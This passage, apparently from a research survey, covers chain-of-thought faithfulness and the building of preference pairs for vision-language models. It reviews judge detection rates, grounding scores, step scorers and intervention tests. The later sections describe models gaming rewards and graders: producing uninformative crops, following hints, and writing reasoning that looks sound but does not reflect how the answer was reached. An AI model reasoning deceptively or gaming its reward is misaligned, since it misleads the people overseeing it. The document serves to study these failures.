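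Each judge gave three verdicts per solution, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the judges accepted the unedited solutions and how many percentage points that rate fell after each edit. This drop is the detection rate, and a negative value means the judge accepted slightly more solutions after the edit.

| | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited solutions accepted | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
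| Detection: changed number | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Detection: missing ending | 7.8 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Detection: wrong answer only | 74.8 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Detection: wrong answer throughout | 68.3 | 43.6 | 28.3 |

The judges rarely detected the first two edits, which keep the right answer. The two larger judges mainly detected wrong answers, and they accepted these more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. R1-distill, the judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, accepted even most wrong answers.

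Changing a number is a weak test of whether a judge can follow an argument, because Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the number. Many of the edits may just be typos in side calculations. The solutions are also very long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, but the judges also missed the edits on the fifth, a set of Portuguese school exams with a median of 3,700. All of the problems are text-only mathematics, and none of the judges is a leading lab's largest model.

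This result makes CoT-Pass@k harder to interpret. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered the share of solved problems by 19.7 points for an older generation of models but by only 4.1 points for the current one. Better reasoning could explain part of that change, but we can't tell how much from a judge that misses false steps when the answer is right.

An edit can still be unsafe for training even if the judges didn't notice it. They had no examples of the edits to learn from, but DPO trains the model on thousands of labelled pairs, so it can learn a pattern that no judge would mention. To find such patterns, whoever builds the dataset has to train a detector on the pairs.

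### One false claim about the image

The judges' high scores on M-JudgeBench's visual errors don't show that they used the images, since the edited text may have been enough. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, designed a test to separate the two. They start from a correct trace, change one claim about the image to a plausible false value and keep the surrounding text fluent. The text alone shouldn't reveal the error. Each judge then scores the trace with the original image and with four variants:

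1. a re-encoded copy with the same content
2. a blank image
3. an image from a different question
4. an edited image that makes the false claim true

For the cups, a trace might claim four red cups and two blue ones, and the edited photo would contain an extra red cup. A judge that uses the photo should reject the trace with the original and accept it with the edited version. The *grounding score* V measures this as

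$$V = F - N$$

where F is how often the verdict changes with the edited image and N is how often it changes with the re-encoded copy. The study also measures *detection* D, the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct trace above the false one with the original image.

The false claim can change the final answer, and in some questions, such as those about US state capitals, it is the answer. The study therefore holds the text fixed while the image changes, but doesn't compare traces that share an answer.

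The table shows averages over four datasets. ChartQA supplied 100 questions, HallusionBench 104, MathVista only 16 and ScienceQA only 22, so small differences mean little.

| Judge | Grounding score V | Detection D | Estimated share of edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
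| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from the paper's main theoretical result. Let π₁ be how often the judge reads the relevant detail correctly in the original image, and π₂ how often it does so in the edited one. If the verdict depends only on whether this reading agrees with the trace, and the text gives no clue, then

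$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (D - V) - N$$

A low grounding score may mean that the judge ignores the image, or that it uses the image but misses the edit. On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits whose detail it could otherwise read. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore warn that a low score shows only that the verdict didn't follow this edit, not that the judge ignores images.

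Six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset were false alarms, where V was below 0.20 but D was above one half. The clearest was Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, which preferred the correct trace every time but had a grounding score of zero. Its raw scores changed when the image changed, but they seldom crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. The paper's term for these cases, "certified", is a little strong, because the detection rates have no error margins and some come from very small samples.

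Blanking the image is a poor substitute for editing it, because a judge can change its verdict when the image is missing even if it never checked what the image showed. The four proprietary judges changed their verdict 77% of the time for a blank image and 57% for a mismatched one. Four general-purpose open models did so 24% and 41% of the time, respectively.

The study's own mistakes show how easily text can reveal an error. In the first version of the state-capital questions, the highlighted state's name appeared in the trace, so a judge could reject the wrong capital from general knowledge. The team removed the name from the trace, but it was still in the question. They fixed that too, but the false capital was usually missing from the answer options, which could also reveal the error. Correcting this cut the set from 48 questions to 22. Judges without the image then picked the correct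 trace 36% to 64% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

Eight of the nine judges are a generation behind the current leading models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, had the best result, so newer judges may miss fewer edits.

### How step scorers respond to errors and rewording

Process reward models score each step of a trace. A builder could use one to check whether a corrupted step is worse than the original, but only if the score reflects the error and not the wording. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on mathematics solutions that GPT-4o had altered in several ways. The table shows the average change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

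| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless rewording barely changed either scorer's results, so wording alone probably wouldn't make them reject a trace. This may slightly overstate their stability, because the team gave extra checks to rewordings that changed the score a lot and could discard them. Skywork also failed to penalize most false assumptions. Qwen gave almost the same score when the question was hidden, so it may be judging whether the solution looks consistent rather than whether it solves the problem.

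*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested more kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted mistakes into correct mathematics solutions, and the resulting benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. The best models scored 68.8 on a measure that combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, compared with 83.8 for people. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found that over 92% of the modifications were correct, so some labels are wrong. The benchmark distinguishes types of error but doesn't compare errors that change the final answer with errors that don't.

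Some models are strongly biased toward accepting steps as correct, which is not apparent from the overall score. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of correct steps accurately but only 21.2% of faulty ones. The figures for RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B were 95.0% and 13.0%. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

One part of PRMBench contains alternative correct solutions to the same problem, and most models scored above 90 on it. These scores alone don't show that the models tolerate different wording, because this part has no faulty steps and a model that approves everything would also do well. For the same reason, a test of harmless rewording is informative only alongside a test with real errors.

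For step contradictions, where one step conflicts with another, people scored 85.0 and the best model scored 72.3. Contradictions are in principle the easiest fault to detect, since finding them requires neither the image nor outside knowledge, but these models still missed many. Dataset builders therefore can't rely on them to remove contradictory traces before training.

### Controls a builder can run

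Four controls cover most of these marks. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but apparently not on same-answer reasoning traces.

| Control | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Published trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier that sees no image | It picks the chosen trace about half the time, so it has found no mark in the text | It does clearly better, so something in the text reveals the label | Yes, on preference data |
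| Have the same editor reword the chosen trace | The trained model treats the rewording like the original, so it isn't rejecting edits as such | It marks the rewording down, so it has learned to avoid edited text | Yes, on image captions |
| Match the lengths | The benefit of training remains, so length didn't cause it | The benefit shrinks, so length caused part of it | Partly, in tests of reward models |
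| Add an image of which the corrupted trace is true | The preference reverses with the image, so the model uses the image | It doesn't reverse, so the model relied on the text or missed the difference | Yes, in training VLMs and testing judges |

The easiest control is **a classifier without the image**, and it should come first. The builder trains a text model to tell the two traces apart on some of the pairs, then tests it on pairs from other questions so that it can't rely on memorised answers. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% could be due to chance but 60% could not.

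The classifier should score close to 50% on errors like "four red cups" or "a glass table", but it ought to catch a broken link from the text alone. The builder therefore has to test the three kinds of error separately.

Data that fail can still be useful. Li and colleagues used a text-only reward model to find pairs it got wrong, then gave those pairs more weight when training the full model. Average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

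If the same editor also rewords the chosen trace without changing its meaning, its style appears in both traces. For example, "There are three red cups" in the chosen trace might become "one can see three red cups", while the rejected trace says "one can see four red cups". Someone has to check that the reworded trace is still true.

The best evidence for this control comes from Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. Earlier researchers had trained CLIP to reject captions with one altered detail. Kamath and colleagues suspected that this taught the model to treat every alteration as a mistake, and tested it with harmless ones. For an image of brown grass, the scores were:

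| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained on false captions | Trained on false and reworded captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

A model trained with false captions ranked the true caption "brown" above the false caption "blue", but it ranked "chestnut", which was also true, last. Across the full test, requiring both true captions to score higher than the false one lowered the accuracy of models trained this way by up to 38.7%. Part of that drop occurs because guessing would succeed a third of the time with three captions, compared with half the time with two. Adding reworded captions to the training reduced the problem, and the model kept most of its gains on the older benchmarks.

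The harmless rewording has to resemble the edit. Training with harmless changes of word order helped only with word order, and training with synonyms only with synonyms. When the edit changes a count, a builder could reword the phrase that contains it, such as changing "three red cups" to "a trio of red cups". Rewording some other sentence would leave the altered phrase as a clue.

The builder can match the lengths of the two traces by keeping only pairs with nearly equal token counts or by asking the editor for a fixed length. The comparison should use the same number of pairs with and without matching, because a smaller dataset could also weaken the result. If the result holds after matching, length doesn't explain it, but other differences between the traces still might. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the text-only models stayed accurate after length balancing, so a builder who only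 matches length could miss most of the problem.

For the photo with three red cups and two blue ones, the sound trace is chosen. The builder then adds a second photo, with four red cups and two blue ones, and swaps the labels. Both traces answer yes for both photos, and only the photo determines which count is right.

This defeats any rule based on the text alone. Let m be the DPO margin, β times the gap between the two log-ratios. If the model ignores the image, m is the same for both photos, and the average loss is

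$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\right] = \log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{m}{2}\right) \geq \log 2$$

The loss is lowest at m = 0, where the model has no preference. Learning to avoid "one can see" would raise the loss on one photo more than it would lower the loss on the other.

*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) trains VLMs in this two-way manner, preferring each response with the image it matches. It argues that if training always favoured the original image, a model could learn to reject the other one for its style, especially when an image editor made it. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) compared several kinds of second image. Its two-way method beat an earlier method that changes the image but not the response, except when the second image was completely black. The exception makes sense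 because a black image doesn't make the other response true.

Finding suitable images is the hard part. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) had a VLM check 100 pairs from an existing multi-image preference dataset and found only 21 were symmetric. It also warns that if the images differ too coarsely, a model can tell them apart without careful visual reasoning. Khanbayov and Kurban tried recolouring objects in photographs, but after seven rounds of fixes only 70% of the edits were valid. In their sample, 16 of the 30 invalid edits were too faint to notice. On charts, all 50 edits that people checked were valid, so a builder might start with charts or computer-drawn scenes.

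Even with both images, editing can leave a subtler clue. If the original photo always goes with the original text and the edited photo with the edited text, the model can match them by signs of editing without counting the cups. Rewording the sound trace helps with the text. For the photo, the builder can apply the same image editor to an irrelevant area of the original, such as a patch of wall. Khanbayov and Kurban ran a similar check on their judges, and the grounding scores changed by only 0.025 on average, but a model trained on many such images has more chances to learn the signs of editing.

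The second image also can't help with broken links, because no photo makes "one red cup and two blue ones, so yes" a sound answer to the question. The builder therefore has no case in which to prefer that answer.

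## Whether the answer comes to depend on the reasoning

A model could learn to avoid every false statement about a photo and still not base its answers on its reasoning. Researchers look for this with an intervention test, which applies the cut-and-continue check for edited traces to the model's own reasoning. For example, they change "three red cups" to "one red cup" in a trace the model wrote, delete everything after that point and let the model finish. Repeating this for many questions shows how often the answers change.

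If the model now answers no, its answer depended on the count. If it still answers yes, it may never have used the count, or it may have looked at the photo again or corrected the mistake.

Many studies report only the change in accuracy, which can hide changed answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and mistakes inserted into its reasoning turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, although at least 20 answers have changed. A small drop in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the answers don't depend on the reasoning, though a large drop does show that they do.

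### Wrong words and wrong image crops

Some VLMs can zoom in while they reason, so their traces alternate between text and crops of the image. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by altering either the text T or the crops V and leaving the other as it was. For the text, GPT-4o inserted a small mistake. For the crops, the team substituted a different region of the image that hardly overlapped with the original one. If A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two effects are

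$$\begin{aligned}
\text{textual effect} &= \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(T), V] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V]\\
\text{visual effect} &= \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, do(V)] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid T, V]
\end{aligned}$$

where *do* marks the part that the team altered. The table gives both effects in percentage points on V\* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in high-resolution images. SCCM is a model that the team trained itself.

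| Model | Text altered: V\* | HR 4K | HR 8K | Crops altered: V\* | HR 4K | HR 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| SCCM | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

Wrong text lowered accuracy for every model. Wrong crops had no statistically significant average effect on DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces.

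The design supports a narrower conclusion because the text stays the same when the crop changes. If the model has already written "the car in this crop is red", it can base its answer on that sentence. The crop may have affected the answer earlier by shaping the text, but this comparison does not measure that effect. The model also still has the full image.

SCCM training tries to make the crops matter more by adding a term to the reward in reinforcement learning:

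$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the correct format. The sufficiency term r_s is 1 if a separate VLM can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term r_m is larger for smaller crops. Without it, the model learned to select huge regions, sometimes the entire image. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

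After this training, GPT-4o could answer 76% of the V\* questions from the model's crops alone, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, the team's main baseline. The crops became much more informative, but the answers depended on them only slightly more. The 3.7-point drop on V\* is consistent with seven of the 191 answers changing from right to wrong.

The effect of wrong text grew far more. On V\*, a mistake in the text lowered Pixel-Reasoner's score by 8.2 points and SCCM's by 17.8, even though the new reward applied only to the crops. The two models were also trained on different reinforcement learning data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and their measures of faithfulness.

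### Reasoning about a different picture

A more drastic intervention replaces the whole trace with one about another image. *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, CVPR 2026) tests this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each model first wrote a text description or a scene graph, then answered a question from the GQA benchmark with that text in its input. In the swapped condition, the text came from a different, randomly chosen image and question.

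| Input besides the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Image and own description | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| Image and swapped description | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Image and own scene graph | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Image and swapped scene graph | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Own description, no image | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| Swapped description, no image | 7.4% | 16.2% |
| Own scene graph, no image | 43.4% | 44.2% |
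| Swapped scene graph, no image | 19.1% | 10.3% |

When the models had the image, the swap changed accuracy by less than a point. A scene graph raised the smaller model's accuracy by about 4.5 points, but a graph of the wrong image helped almost as much, so most of the gain can't have come from the graph's description of the scene. Without the image, the same swaps lowered accuracy by 22 to 34 points. The models could therefore use the text, but relied on it little when they also had the image.

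However, a description of an unrelated picture is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A model that ignores a paragraph about a beach when the question is about cups might still be misled by a plausible false step such as "one red cup". The swap shows that these models can answer without a relevant trace, but it doesn't test how they treat a false step of this kind.

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Their method, rationale-enhanced decoding, computes the probability of each next word y twice, once from the image x and question q and once from the trace r and question, and multiplies the results:

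$$\hat p(y) \propto p(y \mid x, q)\; p(y \mid r, q)^{\lambda}$$

The constant λ sets how much the trace affects the answer. Suppose the image alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while a trace with the wrong count gives 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.21. The answer depends on the trace by construction, whether the trace is right or wrong. The paper reports higher accuracy on several benchmarks, and larger gains when GPT-4 supplied better traces.

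### What reinforcement learning does to the link

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the one with the cups. They started a model's trace with a statement supporting a wrong option and let the model continue. They mainly tested five VLMs that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, using questions about counting and spatial relations.

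The false start lowered accuracy substantially, and adding "but I think" after it recovered much of the loss. For two models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the false start pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero. Others resisted it better, but many of their correct answers followed a trace that argued for a different option. The models that best resisted the false start also contradicted their own reasoning most often, even on unaltered questions.

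The answers of SpaceR, one of the resistant models, apparently depended mostly on which option it already favored before the intervention. The team recorded the probability of the correct option before the intervention and tested how well it predicted which right answers would remain correct after it. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.95 for SpaceR and 0.64 for Vision-R1.

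Replacing the reasoning with an uninformative sentence also did little harm. Accuracy rose in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was 2.3 points.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose during training, including after false starts, but the answers generally agreed with the traces less often, as one would expect if the model was learning to reach the right answer regardless of what it had written. Results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so the trend is more reliable than any single curve.

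Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the trace's conclusion agrees with the answer, as judged by a language model. This is weaker than causal faithfulness, because a model that picks its answer first and then writes a matching trace would score perfectly.

The team also tested four proprietary models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less often than the open models. The comparison isn't exact, because the team couldn't write the start of the proprietary models' traces and had to ask for it in the prompt.

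### A reward for giving the same answer twice

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers and introduces a reward to discourage it. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, 18.4% of Video-R1-7B's responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. A reward based on the answer penalizes the good reasoning in the first group and reinforces the bad reasoning in the second.

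ACRE has the model write a trace and choose an option, then shuffles the options and asks for a second answer using the same trace. The extra reward is highest when both answers are right. This tests whether the answer is stable when the options are shuffled, but not whether a false step would change it, because ACRE doesn't corrupt the trace.

The table compares the model after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, after ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO (which scores each response against others to the same question), and after ACRE.

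| Measure | Fine-tuning | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer agree, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Trace and answer agree, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two maths benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

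GRPO made traces and answers agree less often, and ACRE reversed this. When people checked 50 MathVista responses from each model, they found that the trace and answer agreed in 88% of responses after fine-tuning, 82% after GRPO and 90% after ACRE. The difference between ACRE and fine-tuning is one response out of 50.

The shuffling score is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. The fine-tuned model's traces often end with something like "the answer is (C)". After the options are shuffled, a model that follows its trace and picks (C) chooses a different option and fails, while a model that ignores the trace and answers from the video again passes. ACRE may teach models to name an option's content instead of its letter, which would be useful, but the reward can't distinguish a model that uses its trace from one that doesn't. A stricter version would add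 a second trace supporting another option and check that the answer changes to match it.

### Following a mistake or recovering from it

The more closely an answer follows the trace, the more damage a wrong trace does. Let p be the share of traces that support the right answer, q the model's accuracy when it answers without regard to its trace, and d the share of questions on which it follows the trace. If these are independent,

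$$\text{accuracy} = d\,p + (1-d)\,q$$

Making a model follow its reasoning trace more often (raising d) improves accuracy only if following the trace gives the right answer more often than ignoring it (p is greater than q). If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, a model that follows its trace half the time gets 75% of questions right, and one that always follows it gets 70%. A builder who wants both accuracy and dependence therefore has to improve the reasoning steps too. Negatives with false counts could do that by raising p, while negatives with broken links are meant to raise d.

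The opposite aim is recovery, in which the model reaches the right answer despite an earlier mistake. After "there is one red cup and there are two blue cups", a model can do three things:

| Continuation | Answer | Does the answer follow from the whole trace? |
|---|---|---|
| "One is fewer than two, so no" | Wrong | Yes |
| "So yes" | Right | No |
| "Wait, there are three red cups, so yes" | Right | Yes |

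A test that counts only changed answers as faithful gives the open correction in the last row the same mark as the unexplained "yes" above it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this by scoring a continuation according to what the model does with the inserted step:

$$\delta = \begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[a' = a] & \text{if the model openly corrects the step}\\ \mathbb{1}[a' = \phi(a)] & \text{if it follows the step}\end{cases}$$

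Here a is the original conclusion, a′ is the conclusion after the intervention, and φ(a) is the conclusion that the inserted step implies. For instance, if the step shifts every option forward one letter, A should become B. The first and last rows of the cups table would both count as faithful.

Six text-only reasoning models met this standard 46% to 58% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 49% to 68% of the time on general-knowledge questions. The wording of the inserted step made a large difference. The model QwQ handled shifted option letters faithfully in 40% of GPQA cases when the step looked like ordinary forward reasoning, and in 69% when it looked like a revision of earlier work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook ordinary steps and continue on their earlier path.

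### Silent recovery

Models can also recover from an error without writing a correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into text-only reasoning. In one example, "3 + 4 = 6" led to a result of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

On school-level problems from GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected a mistake in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%. On the harder MATH500 problems, its figures were 82% and 11%. Models can therefore often correct mistakes openly, but how often they do so varies greatly between them.

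The R1 models may have used their traces even when they recovered silently, because they still recovered when the team hid the question and left them only the corrupted trace to work from. The answer probably depended on the other numbers in the trace while the model corrected the faulty sum. An answer can therefore depend on some steps in a trace but not others.

Tests with inserted mistakes may also overstate how well models recover from their own. In unaltered GSM8K traces, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases and still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those. Phan and colleagues infer that models rarely use their ability to recover on their own mistakes. A simpler explanation is that models tend to make mistakes they can't recognise, whereas a model that can add 3 and 4 will notice that an inserted 6 is wrong. Similarly, a VLM that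 sees three cups may recover from an inserted "one", but if it has mistaken a shadow for a cup, it has no better count to return to.

### Training a model to recover

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) directly trains a model to recover from bad reasoning. It collects a small model's failed solutions to mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, a stronger model continues from the first part of a failed solution and earns a reward if it reaches the right answer. Only the words the stronger model wrote count towards the training update, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the bad opening. This is similar in spirit to the correction pairs in *Long Listening Thoughts*.

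The method adjusts the difficulty for each problem. If ρ is the share of the failed solution that the model has to start from and s is its success rate over 16 attempts, then

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + 0.2\,(s - 0.75)$$

with ρ kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the next opening is longer by 5% of the failed solution, and if only half succeed, it is shorter by the same amount.

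Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.6% with GRPO to 42.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 43.0% to 44.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Using openings from correct solutions lowered accuracy below that of GRPO alone, to 36.6% and 39.6%. However, responses were almost twice as long during training, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than better handling of errors.

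One problem asks for the sum of all enrolments between 150 and 200 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The failed opening includes the claim that 103 is between 150 and 200, and it ends with a total of 392. The trained model writes that it will re-evaluate the problem, finds all nine numbers and gets 1,575. It doesn't identify the mistake, but the reader can see that it abandoned the earlier reasoning and follow the new argument to the answer.

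The reward doesn't require this openness, since a model that continued with "so the answer is 1,575" would get the same reward. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers depend on the reasoning after the recovery.

If a model explicitly corrects an error in its reasoning, most of the conflict between following that reasoning and recovering from the error goes away, but only if the correction affects the answer. A tester can check this by editing the correction, for example by changing "three" to "zero" in "there is one red cup; wait, there are three". If the model still answers "yes" when the edit should make the answer "no", the correction did not affect the answer.

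Pairs of traces with the same final answer could teach a model the difference between correcting an error and leaving it uncorrected. Both traces would start with "there is one red cup". The chosen one would correct the count and answer yes, and the rejected one would answer yes without correcting it. The shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, as in *Long Listening Thoughts*. RC-DPO's added loss, by contrast, doesn't favour a correction.

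### Accuracy without sound steps

If traces help because models use their content, training on irrelevant traces should hurt. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote out a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the cell n with the lowest value of

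$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the distance already travelled and h(n) an estimate of the distance left. Each line of the trace records a cell's coordinates and these two numbers, so an invalid step is easy to identify.

Models trained on correct traces often found a valid path after an invalid search. Other models were trained on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the search from a different maze. These models solved about as many mazes as the ones trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further reinforcement learning helped the models solve more mazes but didn't consistently make their traces more valid.

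The models had no prior language training and learned only one task, so the result may not carry over to a VLM that can already read and describe a scene. But Gemma, an ordinary pretrained model, similarly gained from a scene graph of the wrong picture. In both cases, something other than the content must have helped, perhaps the extra computation from a longer text. *DenoiseRL* also hints at this. With openings made of random tokens, the smaller model averaged 40.5%, slightly better than GRPO's 39.6%.

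Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, support a middle position, in which the form of the reasoning matters more than whether each example is correct. Their task was to decide whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact, which always takes the same four steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 explanations written by people, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 100,000 questions with known answers. In a second version, GPT-4.1 first made a quarter of the explanations incorrect while preserving the four steps.

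After fine-tuning, the model trained with the incorrect explanations was about 2 points worse on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. After reinforcement learning, it scored 77.7 and the other model scored 77.2. A model trained by reinforcement learning without any explanations scored 74.3, so the explanations helped even though a quarter of them were wrong. Pang and colleagues limit the claim to tasks with a fixed procedure. They expect other tasks, such as varied mathematics problems, to need different strategies for different questions.

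The early loss of 2 points suggests that the model did learn from the false steps, and that later training only had to restore right answers, which it could do with or without sound steps. The false steps may therefore have done harm, but the results still show that a gain in accuracy can't be treated as a gain in faithfulness. When training on edited pairs raises a benchmark score, the model may be using better steps, or it may have learned a useful format or started writing more. A builder can narrow this down by training a second model on the same number of pairs, with rejected traces taken from other questions. If that model improves just as much, the particular errors didn't matter.

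### Rewarding the text of the reasoning

Rewarding the reasoning directly carries a different risk, that the text will come to look sound without showing how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues saw a form of this when they tried an earlier reward that encourages models to zoom in. The model kept producing crops, but the share of questions that could be answered from them collapsed. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, rewarding right answers with matching reasoning did keep the two in agreement. When some training questions also came with right or wrong hints, the model tended to follow the correct ones, which earned full reward without requiring it to judge whether a hint was true. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which prevents them from rewarding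 reasoning for looking good.

One reason to supervise reasoning steps is that traces and answers can become less consistent when the reward ignores the trace's content, as Zhao and colleagues and the ACRE team both found. A reward can also depend on what a step does instead of how it reads. For example, SCCM's reward requires the crops to contain enough information for another model to answer the question, which a fluent but empty trace can't satisfy.

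Preference training on same-answer negatives is a form of step supervision, so it has the same benefit and risk. The risk is probably smaller when the label comes from a known edit to a known fact, such as a count in a computer-drawn scene, than when a judge model picks the trace that seems better. The risk remains because a model can learn to write a correct step, such as "three red cups", and still answer without using it.

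### Testing before and after training

None of these studies trained on same-answer negatives, so they can't show whether training on them strengthens the link between steps and answer. Running the intervention test on the same held-out questions before and after training could show this. For each question, the tester would insert a broken-link error, an absorbed error and an irrelevant error, and let the model continue.

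After "one red cup", a model that uses its steps should either answer no or openly correct the count, so training should raise the share of continuations that do either. After "four red cups" or "a glass table", the answer should stay yes. If training makes the model change its answer after all three, it has either become easier to disturb in general or learned to distrust edited text. With 400 questions, a rise from 30% to 40% would be about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect.

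The tester should run each test with and without the picture. Gemma followed the text only when it had no picture, and a model that still does this after training has not learned to rely on its reasoning steps in normal use. The tester should also run the same test on a model trained on wrong-answer pairs, to check whether any change comes from holding the answer fixed.
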